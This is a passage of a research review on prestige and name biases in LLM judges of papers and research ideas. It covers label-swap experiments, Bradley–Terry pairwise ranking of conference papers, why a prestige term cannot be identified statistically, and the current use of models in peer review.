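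The nearest evidence comes from experiments that put the names of AI models on texts or code. *BiasScope* (2026), a catalogue of biases in LLM judges, uses the term "compassion fade" for rating the same content differently under a well-known model name than under an anonymous one. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rated blog posts written by the same three models. The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post.

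That pattern looks like an effect of reputation, but the names on the posts were also the judges' names. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that real model names leave it unclear whether a judge is responding to a product's reputation or to its own identity. Invented names avoid this problem because no judge can mistake one for its own.

*Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* tested code review using both real and meaningless names. In English, Qwen3.6-27B treated code labelled with any Anthropic model more favourably than code labelled with a meaningless name or any model from its own maker, Alibaba. OpenAI's gpt-oss, by contrast, ranked its own family first. The judge that was easiest on OpenAI names was hardest on Gemma, a family of Google models. Gemma labels changed 34 of 126 decisions from merging the code to testing it first. Google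 is well known, so fame alone can't explain these preferences.

An LLM judge may also treat its own maker differently from other companies. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own makers' controversies than about other companies', while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear difference. Discussing a scandal differs from reviewing a paper, but a high score from Claude for an Anthropic paper could come from bias towards its maker as easily as from the company's prestige.

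### Quality, breadth and practical reach

Even a clear preference for research on well-known products would not always be a bias. Suppose two teams use the same careful method to look for dangerous medical advice, one in ChatGPT and the other in an assistant that a single hospital built for its staff. The studies are equally sound, so a judge has no reason to score either one higher for soundness. But it has good reason to score the ChatGPT study higher for impact, because an error in ChatGPT could harm far more people.

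"Impact" combines at least two qualities. Reach is how many people or systems a finding affects now, and breadth is how many different problems it helps solve. A fix for one company's app can reach millions of people without applying to any other product, while a theorem about learning algorithms may apply to all of them but change nothing in practice for years. A ranking that puts theoretical papers low may therefore reflect a preference for reach over breadth, without any preference for famous names.

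Company laboratories also have advantages. They can examine a model's internal workings, use records of how people use it and afford larger experiments. These advantages should show in a paper's text, where a judge can assess them without knowing the company's name. But a company that studies its own product has a conflict of interest, which is a reason for more caution.

A single overall score can hide the effect of company and product names. If a judge gives a company's paper on a popular product an 8 and a university's paper on an unknown system a 6, the two-point difference could come from better evidence, wider reach or the names. Separate scores for soundness, breadth and reach would at least show on which of these the judge rated the papers differently.

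A name is likely to matter most when quality is hard to assess. In Chu and Hou's experiment, the brand mattered most when the specifications did not favour either product. Research proposals can also be hard to assess. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about the better of two AI safety proposals 60% of the time across 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement between humans was 77%. A judge that can barely tell two proposals apart could rely on a company's name to choose between them.

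### A two-by-two test

A direct test could start with papers that evaluate an AI assistant and make four versions of each. The authors work either at Google DeepMind or at a well-known university, and the assistant is either ChatGPT or a system with an invented name. The university is well known so that the test doesn't simply compare a famous institution with an obscure one. Google DeepMind doesn't make ChatGPT, so no company is studying its own product. The table gives made-up average scores out of ten.

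| Affiliation and system | Soundness | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| University, invented system | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| University, ChatGPT | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Company, invented system | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Company, ChatGPT | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The average effects on soundness are:

company effect = [(6.2 − 6.0) + (6.7 − 6.1)] / 2 = 0.4

product effect = [(6.1 − 6.0) + (6.7 − 6.2)] / 2 = 0.3

interaction = (6.7 − 6.1) − (6.2 − 6.0) = 0.4

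The interaction measures how much more the company's name raises the score when the paper is about ChatGPT. Here, the company's name adds 0.2 points to a paper on the invented system and 0.6 to one on ChatGPT. An experimenter who compared only the first and last rows would find a gap of 0.7 points but could not tell how much of it came from the company, the product or the combination.

Naming ChatGPT, by contrast, adds 1.5 points to the impact score under either affiliation, which could be a reasonable allowance for its larger number of users. A fifth version could test this by stating that the invented system has as many users as ChatGPT. If the university's impact score then rose from 5.0 to 6.2, the number of users would explain 1.2 of the 1.5 points, leaving 0.3 for the name and its other associations. The judge might reject the statement as implausible because the name of such a popular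 assistant should be familiar, so it may be better to ask it to assume that both systems have the same number of users.

Soundness scores also need careful interpretation, because a product's name can carry useful information. A judge may rate a reported result about ChatGPT as more or less believable based on how ChatGPT usually behaves, but it can't make that check for an invented system. As with universities, a separate clarity score would help distinguish this use of the name from a halo effect.

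Popov's results suggest using many papers instead of scoring a few papers many times. If the true effect of the company's name varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average effect across four papers has a standard error of at least 0.4 / √4 = 0.2, however many times the judge scores each paper. With 100 papers scored once in each version, and run-to-run noise of 0.5 points per score, the standard error falls to about 0.06. The interaction is harder to measure because run-to-run noise adds twice as much error to it as to the company effect. If noise were the only source of error, measuring the interaction with the same precision would take four times as many papers.

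The test also needs judges from several companies, with each company's name on some of the papers, so that the experimenters can separately measure a judge's bias toward its own maker. Replacing one invented system name with another would provide a baseline. The experimenters should also check whether the judge can still identify ChatGPT after they change the name, since screenshots or familiar benchmark results could reveal it.

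Finally, each paper could appear in a sound version and in one with a planted error. In Chu and Hou's experiment, a famous brand usually lost to a product with clearly better specifications. The two versions would similarly test whether a flawed paper from a famous company still scores below a sound one from a university, and how much the company's name narrows the gap.

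## Ranking thousands of papers by pairwise comparison

A ranking may still show prestige effects when authors' names are hidden. In *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini choose the better of two papers millions of times, then used its choices to rank papers from five conferences. The model received no author names, yet its top papers were more concentrated in a few institutions than those chosen by human reviewers.

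For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate papers one at a time. The model wrote three reviews of each paper in separate calls, and a fourth call combined them into a rating from 1 to 10. Most ratings were 6 or 7, so they barely separated strong papers from weak ones. A forced choice between two papers avoids this problem because it cannot end in a tie.

### The Bradley–Terry model

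The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which Song and colleagues also used to score websites. It gives each paper i a strength θᵢ and assumes that the chance of one paper beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)]

Papers of equal strength each win half the time. A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

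Suppose a judge compares papers A and B 30 times and picks A 20 times. The judge also compares B and C 30 times and picks B 20 times, but never compares A with C. The odds of A beating B are 2 to 1, so the difference in their strengths, θ_A − θ_B, is ln 2 = 0.69, and the same holds for B and C. Setting C's strength to 0 puts B's at 0.69 and A's at 1.39. The model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

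Because the model can fill gaps, it can rank the 7,158 papers from ICLR 2024 using only a small fraction of their more than 25 million pairs. However, it assumes that all papers lie on a single scale. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers C to A because C is about robotics, no set of strengths can reproduce all three choices.

The strengths are also only relative. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) notes that adding the same number to every strength changes nothing, so the model can order the papers but cannot show whether any is good enough to publish. A conference has to choose the cut-off. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026), which applies the same model to ICLR 2025 papers, accepts those above a preset rank.

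Repeated comparisons reduce random error but not bias. If a judge picks the paper from a famous laboratory 57% of the time when two papers are equally good, that preference adds ln(57/43) = 0.28 to the strength of every paper from a famous laboratory. If strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an average paper from a famous laboratory moves from the middle of the ranking to about the 61st percentile.

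### What the model read

The prompt told GPT-4o mini to act as the area chair of a leading machine-learning conference who could select only one of two papers. The model had to weigh novelty, significance, clarity, methodology and practical implications, write a short assessment of each paper, and then choose. It received each paper's title, abstract, figure and table captions, and main text. The prompt had no field for authors or affiliations.

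The main text may still have contained some identifying details. Zhang and colleagues downloaded the PDFs from OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, but do not say which version they used. For accepted papers, OpenReview usually shows the final version, which can include acknowledgements and links to a laboratory's code.

For EMNLP, a language-processing conference, and CoRL, a robotics conference, the model compared every pair of papers in both orders. For ICLR 2023, ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2023, it judged three million random ordered pairs from each conference, at about $1,350 per conference. Each ICLR 2024 paper took part in about 840 comparisons. Because each paper appeared first about as often as second, a general bias toward one position should largely cancel out.

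### How often researchers cited the selected papers

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by the average number of citations that their accepted papers from ICLR 2024 went on to receive.

| How the papers were selected | Average citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, pairwise | 20.00 |
| Human decisions | 19.36 |
| GPT-4o mini, pairwise, same mix of research areas as the human choices | 18.97 |
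| Gemini 2.0 Flash, pairwise | 18.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, pairwise | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, individual ratings | 11.41 |
| Random choice | 8.56 |

Pairwise comparison did much better than individual ratings with the same model, but its lead over human decisions is much less secure. The lead is 0.64 citations per paper, or about 1,430 citations across the 2,235 accepted papers. Citation counts are so uneven that one or two very popular papers could account for that difference. The lead also disappears when the mix of research areas matches that of the papers humans chose.

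GPT-4o mini accepted 41.0% of the papers that human reviewers had accepted at ICLR 2024. At NeurIPS 2021, a second human committee accepted 48.0% of the papers that the first had accepted. Zhang and colleagues describe these rates as roughly on par, but the human committees beat chance by more than 20 points, while the model beat it by about 10. A random selection of the same size would have matched 31% of the human choices at ICLR, which accepted 31% of its papers, and about a quarter at NeurIPS, which accepted about a quarter.

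### Concentration in ten institutions

At ICLR 2023, ten institutions supplied 39 of the papers in GPT-4o mini's top tier (43.8%), compared with 24 of those in the human top tier (27.0%). At ICLR 2024, the figures were 32 (37.2%) and 23 (26.7%). These top tiers are small, with 89 papers each in 2023 and 86 each in 2024.

If the model and the human reviewers favoured these institutions equally, a gap as large as 2023's would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and one as large as 2024's about 14% of the time. This rough calculation assumes that nobody picked the ten institutions by looking at the results. Zhang and colleagues also report a higher Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for the model's selections at every conference. The coefficient is 0 when every institution has the same number of papers and approaches 1 when one institution has nearly all of them. This consistency makes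 chance a less likely explanation than the 2024 figures alone suggest.

However, neither measure uses an institution's prestige. A ranking that took half its top papers from one obscure university would also have a high Gini coefficient. Zhang and colleagues describe the favoured institutions as prestigious, and the largest contributors to ICLR usually are, but they don't report how the model's scores varied with institutional rank. They counted only the first author's affiliation, so a paper with a student as first author and a senior author at Google would count towards the student's university.

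### Recognition after the names are gone

GPT-4o mini may have recognised some of the papers. It identified who wrote six of the ten PNAS articles that Howell and colleagues used, although it had no internet access and the journal published the articles after the model's training data ended. Their titles and authors had already appeared in preprints, working papers and press coverage. With only ten articles, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%, and ordinary conference submissions may be harder to recognise than articles that had attracted press attention.

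Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name the authors, but this is a weak test of whether it could still narrow down who they were. The models that Gloire and Mitra tested did much better when choosing from a shortlist of candidates than when naming an author freely. A judge could also favour a prestigious author without identifying them by name, if it correctly guessed that the paper came from a large company's laboratory.

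Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding and argue that it should be easier to enforce for language models than for human reviewers, because a model receives only the text it is given. But the text itself can reveal who wrote it. This matters more in a ranking of different papers by different people than in a swap test, where recognizing the authors affects every version equally.

The conference dates offer a partial test. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023. ICLR announced its 2023 decisions nine months before that and its 2024 decisions three months after. The model should therefore have recognized the 2023 papers more easily, and the gap in concentration was larger that year, at 15 papers compared with 9 in 2024. But with so few papers, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

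The model does not seem to have relied much on remembered decisions. A table in the June 2025 version of *From Replication to Redesign* shows that the model accepted 42.2% of the papers that humans had accepted at ICLR 2023, about 10 percentage points more than chance. The margin was nearly the same at ICLR 2024, whose decisions the model could not have seen. This doesn't rule out that it recognized the authors.

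Recognising an author also depends heavily on recognising a topic. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 69% of the time when the wrong candidates in Gloire and Mitra's test came from random fields, compared with 42% when they worked on similar topics. Seniority mattered little. The model's shortlist included a paper's most published author about 54% of the time and its least published author about 52% of the time.

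### Research areas

GPT-4o mini's choices differed sharply from human choices by subject. The table gives the acceptance rates at ICLR 2024.

| Research area | GPT-4o mini | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics and autonomy | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Societal considerations | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Optimization | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Learning theory | 0.12 | 0.50 |

ICLR 2023 had a similar pattern, with learning theory at 0.10 for the model and 0.43 for humans. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained more practical material, or that the model struggled with difficult mathematics. The prompt may have contributed, since it listed practical implications among the five criteria. PDF text extraction may also have garbled equations, which would hurt theory papers most. GPT-4o mini is far weaker at mathematics than the leading models of late 2026, so they may not show the same gap.

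A change in the mix of topics could produce much of the concentration without any preference for famous institutions. Suppose ten institutions write 40% of the best applied papers and 20% of the best theory papers. If the top tier were split evenly between applied and theory papers, those institutions would have written 30% of it. If only a tenth of the tier were theory, their share would rise to 38%, an increase close to the gap at ICLR 2024.

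A judge's tendency to reject theory could also hide some of its preference for famous universities. If those universities write a larger share of the best theory papers than of the best applied ones, the judge should choose fewer of their papers. Holding research area fixed would then show a larger preference for them.

Zhang and colleagues could have checked this with their existing data. They built a version of the ranking that accepted the same number of papers from each area as the human reviewers did, but used it only to compare citations. Their later analyses, including the analysis of institutions, use the ranking without this control. Nobody has reported how much of the concentration remains when the number of papers accepted from each area is held fixed.

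The model also favoured crowded topics. Zhang and colleagues converted each abstract into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and measured its distance from the most similar abstract at the same conference. The model's top papers were closer to their nearest neighbours than the papers humans chose. The difference was significant for ICLR 2023, ICLR 2024 and EMNLP but not for CoRL or NeurIPS. Large laboratories may publish more on crowded topics, and papers on those topics have more potential readers to cite them, so this preference could increase both institutional concentration and citations among the selected papers.

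### Writing, resources and quality

Presentation strongly affects GPT-4o mini's judgments. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave it pairs of short answers that made the same factual statements, with authoritative-sounding but empty clauses added to one of them. It chose the padded answer every time, and it also always chose a formatted answer over the same answer without formatting. An academic paper is very different from a short answer, but a laboratory with experienced writers and editors could gain an advantage in the same way.

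Extra resources are harder to separate from merit because a larger experiment can better support a paper's conclusions. But a judge may also reward size that adds nothing to the argument, and the ranking alone cannot show which happened.

Some institutions may also submit better papers. Zhao and colleagues compared human ratings at ICLR 2026 with the standing of authors' institutions, which they sorted into ten tiers using a university ranking and a language model's assessment of companies. They separated papers that had a preprint online before review from those that had none until after the decisions. Among papers without an early preprint, average ratings were still about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on the ten-point scale for the top tier than for the bottom one. An early preprint widened this gap by at most 0.2 points, so most of the advantage did not depend on reviewers being able to look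 the authors up.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage in the group without preprints to content. But reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote a paper that has no preprint, and content includes topic and polish as well as scientific quality. Authors also choose whether to post a preprint, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

If leading institutions submit better papers, a more accurate judge will choose more of their papers. Suppose they submit 20% of all papers, and theirs are better by half a standard deviation on average. If a perfect judge picked the best 1.2% of submissions, the share in ICLR 2024's top tier, 47% of its picks would come from those institutions. If the judge's scores also contained random error that varied as much as quality does, that 47% would fall to 38%. GPT-4o mini's ranking might then be more concentrated among leading institutions because it averages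 out random errors that a small panel of human reviewers cannot.

This argument works only if the remaining errors are small, but all 840 comparisons of a paper come from the same model. If the model gets a theorem wrong in one comparison, it will probably get it wrong in most of the others. The model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the average human ratings at ICLR 2024. The human ratings are noisy too, so the low correlation doesn't show whether they or the model's scores are closer to the truth.

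The mix of topics is the best explanation to check first, because the differences between areas are very large and the calculation needs no new model calls. Testing for recognition would need a new experiment, such as rewording every title and abstract and comparing the papers again.

### Citations as a contaminated target

Its success with citations might suggest that GPT-4o mini chose better papers, whatever their source. But prestige attracts citations too, whatever a paper's quality.

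*The impact factor's Matthew effect* (2009) compared citations to identical papers published in two different journals. The text was the same, so any difference in citations had to come from where it appeared. The copy in the journal with the higher impact factor received about twice as many citations on average. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) suggests one way this could happen. Researchers may find well-known papers sooner, hear about them from colleagues and read them more carefully, which gives those papers more chances to influence later work.

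*From Newborn to Impact* (2025) describes a system that forecasts a new paper's citations by explicitly using the reputation of its authors, institutions and venue, along with the quality of its text. A judge that inferred this reputation from a blinded paper could predict citations better for that reason alone.

Another distortion works against GPT-4o mini. Human reviewers decided which papers appeared at the conference, and acceptance brought those papers more readers. Zhang and colleagues point out that their system matched the human average despite this disadvantage. But the disadvantage would cancel an advantage from another source only if the two were the same size, and nobody has measured either.

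Adjusting the citations for prestige is only a partial solution. *Mitigating Consequences of Prestige in Citations of Publications* (2024) proposes removing the part of them that author and journal prestige can explain, but acknowledges that this generally also removes any useful information those factors carry. If better researchers tend to work at famous institutions, the adjustment removes some of their real advantage.

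Comparing papers from the same university would be more informative. If the ones GPT-4o mini ranked higher also received more citations, the university's fame could not explain the difference. The ranking would then contain information beyond institutional prestige, though the model could still favour one university over another.

### Adding a prestige term to the model

Analysts often try to remove a known bias by adding a term for it to the Bradley–Terry model. Let xᵢ be 1 if paper i comes from a famous institution and 0 otherwise, and split its strength into quality q and a prestige bonus b:

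θᵢ = qᵢ + b × xᵢ

The hope is that the computer will estimate b from the comparisons, leaving a ranking by q alone. It can't, because many different values of b fit equally well. Pick any number c, replace each qᵢ with qᵢ + c × xᵢ, and replace b with b − c:

(qᵢ + c × xᵢ) + (b − c) × xᵢ = qᵢ + b × xᵢ

Every paper's strength and every predicted win are the same as before. In the earlier example, suppose A comes from a famous institution and B and C do not. The next table gives three explanations of the same results.

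| Explanation | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Prestige bonus b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the best paper | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B are equally good | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A is no better than C | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |

In all three, A beats B two-thirds of the time and C 80% of the time. Statisticians call b "not identified" because even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it.

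In July 2026, Xu and colleagues showed that this problem affects a common way of correcting LLM judges. They studied wordiness rather than prestige, but the algebra is the same for any fixed feature of an item. They built 48 pools of short factual answers, each answer in a terse and an elaborated version, and had four small open-weight models compare every pair in both orders. For each pool, they re-estimated the qualities under a range of values for the wordiness bonus. The fit stayed the same to four decimal places, even in the largest pools, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this result, so the pools illustrate the problem more than they test it.

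Software can still return a number for b if the analyst adds a prior, an assumption made before any comparisons about which values are likely. Xu and colleagues show that the usual prior treats quality as unrelated to the feature in question. With a weak prior, the estimated bonus is the average strength of papers from famous institutions minus the average strength of the others. In the example, that is 1.39 − 0.35 = 1.04. Subtracting it leaves A with a quality of 0.35, below B's 0.69. B now ranks first because the prior assumed that papers from famous institutions are no better on average than other papers, which is what the analysis was meant to test.

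Whether such a correction helps depends on how closely the feature is related to quality. GPT-4o mini often preferred the longer answer in a test set where longer answers were usually worse. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to human labels, raised its agreement with human judgments from 58% to 86%. In a set of article summaries where longer ones tended to be better, a correction made without human labels made the selection of the best summaries less accurate.

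In Xu and colleagues' simulations, correcting for prestige began to do harm when the correlation between prestige and quality reached a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. The lowest figure came from small pools and from a judge with a small bias of 0.5. The 57-to-43 preference described earlier is a bias of only 0.28, so the correction could do harm even at a modest correlation.

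*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), published two months later, recommends adding terms for features such as wordiness to a Bradley–Terry model that ranks chatbots. This can work for chatbots because each one writes many answers of different lengths while its general ability stays the same. A paper has only one set of affiliations, so the same method can't separate their effect from the paper's quality. The model can still estimate a preference for the first or second position in a pair, because the same two papers can appear in both orders.

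Adding judges solves only part of the problem. If two judges compare the same papers and one favors papers from famous institutions more often, the model can estimate the difference between their prestige bonuses, but not a bonus they share, because the judges could make the same choices if those papers were better.

### Checking against trusted comparisons

One remedy is to get correct answers for a few comparisons from a more reliable source, such as human experts. Xu and colleagues call these trusted anchors. They apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one does.

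They tested this rule with five judges on 60 pools, drawing 100 different sets of anchors for each pool. With five anchors, the rule applied a harmful correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more, it never did, although 60 pools are too few to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. The rule more often failed to apply corrections that would have helped, applying them 34% of the time with ten anchors and 59% with forty.

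Anchors for prestige would be harder to obtain than anchors for wordiness. Xu and colleagues suggest using people or a stronger model, but both may favour famous institutions too. If they do, a ranking with the same bias will pass the check. It would be safer to use experts who don't know who wrote the papers, or papers whose findings other groups have tried to replicate.

Many anchors would also be uninformative. If the correction changes the winner in only one pair out of ten, about four of 40 randomly chosen anchors will help to decide whether to use it. Choosing pairs on which the corrected and uncorrected rankings disagree would be more efficient. Most of these pairs would compare a paper from a famous institution with one of nearly equal strength from elsewhere, and experts would find many of them hard to judge.

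### Two versions of the same paper

The other remedy is to include the same item twice with different values of the feature and constrain the model to assign both versions the same quality. Xu and colleagues did this with their terse and elaborated answers. The next table shows how strongly the comparisons favoured some values of the wordiness bonus over others. Both rows use the same verdicts and differ only in the analysis.

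| Texts in the pool, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quality for each version | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| One quality for both versions | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

The figures are in nats, a logarithmic unit of evidence. A figure of 10.8 means the best value tried made the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst value did. Zero means every value fitted equally well.

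A swap test can measure the effect of prestige within the ranking by including two copies of the same paper, one credited to a famous institution and the other to an obscure one. The judge would probably notice the swap if it compared the copies directly, so it should compare each with other papers instead. If the famous copy beats a given paper 67% of the time and the obscure copy does so 60% of the time, their odds of winning are about 2 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The prestige bonus is the difference in log odds, ln 2 − ln 1.5 = 0.29, whatever the quality of the copied paper or its opponent.

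Only a sample of papers needs a second version. If 100 papers each had two versions, and each version were compared 32 times with closely matched opponents, the average bonus would have a standard error of about 0.05. That would take 6,400 comparisons, about 0.2% of the number used for each ICLR ranking. The sample should cover many topics because the bonus may differ from paper to paper.

This design measures the effect of a printed label, but the papers that GPT-4o mini ranked had none. To explain the concentration in those rankings, researchers would have to vary whatever else gave the favoured papers their advantage. They could reword the abstracts to make the authors harder to recognise, or rewrite all the papers in the same style. But they couldn't remove a large experiment from a paper and still claim that its quality was unchanged, so only trusted comparisons would help with differences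 in resources.

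## What prestige effects do when models screen submissions and research ideas

A judge's preference for famous institutions does harm when the judge's verdict affects a decision, such as which papers a conference accepts or which idea a laboratory tests first. Rising numbers of submissions make it tempting to leave more of these decisions to models. Boboris reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that the preprint site arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. On October 1, arXiv updated its limits on how many papers people can submit, which Boboris calls a stopgap.

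Conferences have grown even faster. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

### Where models already take part

| Use | What the model receives | Are authors' identities hidden? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 reviews | The submitted PDF | Yes | Human chairs |
| ICLR 2025 feedback | Human reviewers' reports | Yes | Human chairs |
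| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Whatever the reviewer gives it | Yes | Human chairs |
| American Economic Association journals | Manuscripts close to a request for revision | Not stated | Human editors |
| Google's AI co-scientist | Hypotheses that the system wrote itself | There are no authors | The scientist using it |

AAAI has used AI review most extensively. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), by Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review at AAAI-26, in less than a day and for under a dollar each. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and each accompanied at least two human reviews. In its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), AAAI promised that humans would make every decision. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said that the AI review had changed their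 view of the paper.

Some prestige cues could still reach GPT-5. A later check found several papers that revealed their authors through acknowledgements or links to public websites. A second model did the first pass by reading only the finished reviews, so it could easily have missed papers whose reviews didn't mention the authors. It also looked for signs of bias by gender or geography, but one review can't show how GPT-5 would have treated the same paper under another name.

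The venue of earlier work could also matter. When GPT-5 assessed a paper's significance, it searched the web for related work, with instructions to use only papers published in top-tier venues, not preprints. This made it less likely to find the authors' own preprint. But an idea that first appeared in an obscure journal could then look new, and its original authors would lose the credit. Significance was also the system's weakest area in a test with planted flaws, where it found 45% of significance flaws and 76% of correctness flaws.

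At ICLR 2025, the model commented on human reviews but did not write its own. Kim and colleagues cite a randomized study in which 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews. ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned LLMs and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not for judging quality. Acceptance rates under the two policies were within half a percentage point of each other. This is little evidence about prestige effects, because a judge that favours famous authors can move some papers up and others down without changing the average. Reviewers also did not always follow the limits, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use.

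The American Economic Association has an agreement with Refine, whose software looks for technical mistakes in papers. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, states that the association's journals will not use it to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk. Authors receive the comments and choose which to act on. A prestige effect here would have to change which mistakes the software reports, and Alharbi's audit of two other models found no significant effect of that kind. Google's Paper Assistant Tool also gives authors feedback. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that in pilots at ICML and STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

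Blinding is harder for research funders, because an applicant's record is usually part of the application. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to assess grant proposals.

The AI co-scientist, which Google introduced in February 2025, relies much more heavily on a model's judgments. It generates hypotheses and compares them in a tournament, where each win raises a hypothesis's rating and each loss lowers it. A scientist sets the goal and decides what to test, but might look only at the top-rated hypotheses.

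### How a small advantage changes who is selected

Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a paper passes if it scores at least z standard deviations above the average. A prestige cue worth d standard deviations changes the paper's chance of passing to:

chance = 1 − Φ(z − d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. If 10% of papers normally pass, z is 1.28. An advantage of 0.1 raises a paper's chance of passing to 1 − Φ(1.18), or 11.9%.

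| Chance with no advantage | With 0.1 standard deviations | Relative gain | With 0.3 standard deviations | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 35.3% | 11% | 43.0% | 36% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 19% | 16.3% | 63% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 30% | 2.1% | 114% |

The first row uses ICLR 2025's acceptance rate. The relative gain grows as selection tightens because the bell curve falls more steeply near a high cut-off. When only 1% of papers pass, the number that just miss is large compared with the number that pass.

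An advantage of 0.1 standard deviations is close to the editor effect of 0.08 that Howell and colleagues measured in GPT-4o mini. An advantage of 0.3 is plausible for a judge whose scores vary little, as GPT-4o's did for the finance papers.

When the number of places is fixed, an advantage for some papers lowers the chances of the others. If half of all submissions have a prestige cue that raises their scores by 0.1 standard deviations and the conference still accepts 10%, the cut-off rises slightly. About 10.9% of papers with the cue then get in, compared with 9.1% of equally good papers without it.

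Human reviewers can dilute the effect. Suppose a conference averages one LLM score with three human scores, and any two of the four correlate at 0.38, the figure for pairs of double-blind reviewers at WSDM 2017. A cue that raises only the LLM's score by 0.1 standard deviations then raises the average by 0.034 of its own standard deviation. A paper's chance of acceptance goes from 10% to 10.6%, compared with 11.9% if the LLM's score alone decided. But if the LLM decides which papers the humans read, the papers it screens out never get human scores.

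### Ranking ideas before anyone has tested them

A research idea often has no author line, so the most obvious prestige cue is missing. But a proposal can still name a laboratory, model or product. For example, two teams might propose the same method for detecting deception, one in Claude and the other in a little-known open model. As with papers about ChatGPT, Claude's name may be a fair reason to expect wider reach, so deleting it can remove useful information.

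Removing names can also distort the description of an idea. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had an LLM summarise published methods without author names, model names, dates or results. When they checked the summaries in their test set against the papers, about 4% were incomplete and 8% contained errors, some of them minor. A funder that blinded proposals this way would need someone to check the rewritten versions.

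A weak result can correct a good first impression of a finished paper, but an idea has no results yet, so the first impression counts for more. In Heesen's model, an editor should give an author's record more weight when the reviewer's report is less reliable. Reputation is therefore both more useful and more influential for ideas than for papers.

Early ratings of research ideas can be misleading. In an earlier study that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises, experts rated LLM-written ideas as more novel than human ones, by 5.64 to 4.84. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) randomly assigned 24 LLM-written and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours each carrying them out. Reviewers then assessed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The LLM ideas' scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly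 more than the human ideas' scores, and on many measures the human ideas ended up scoring higher.

That study used human reviewers and did not vary prestige. Its design would still suit a prestige test, because random assignment separates an idea from the resources of whoever proposed it. If a famous laboratory carries out its own idea, a good result may come more from its computers and engineers than from the idea.

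The system that produced the LLM ideas generated 4,000 per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which pairs ideas with similar records. Picking only a few ideas from a pool that large means a selection rate closer to the 1% row of the table than to ICLR's acceptance rate, so a small advantage can matter a lot.

Selection also makes its own mistakes hard to detect. Other researchers can still read and build on a rejected paper if its authors post it online, but an idea that nobody tests produces no results. A laboratory that tests only the ideas its judge ranks highest can't learn whether the others were just as good. Testing a few low-ranked ideas chosen at random would give it some evidence.

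Separate scores for novelty, feasibility and other qualities may help less with ideas than with papers. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), human experts compared LLM-written proposals on five dimensions, and the models' rankings on different dimensions correlated above 0.95. *Ideation Arena* attributes this to a general reasoning ability in the models that wrote the proposals, but a halo effect among the experts would produce the same pattern. When two models had similar ratings, experts also preferred the longer proposal 53% to 59% of the time, depending on the dimension.

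### Comparing a judge's choices with later results

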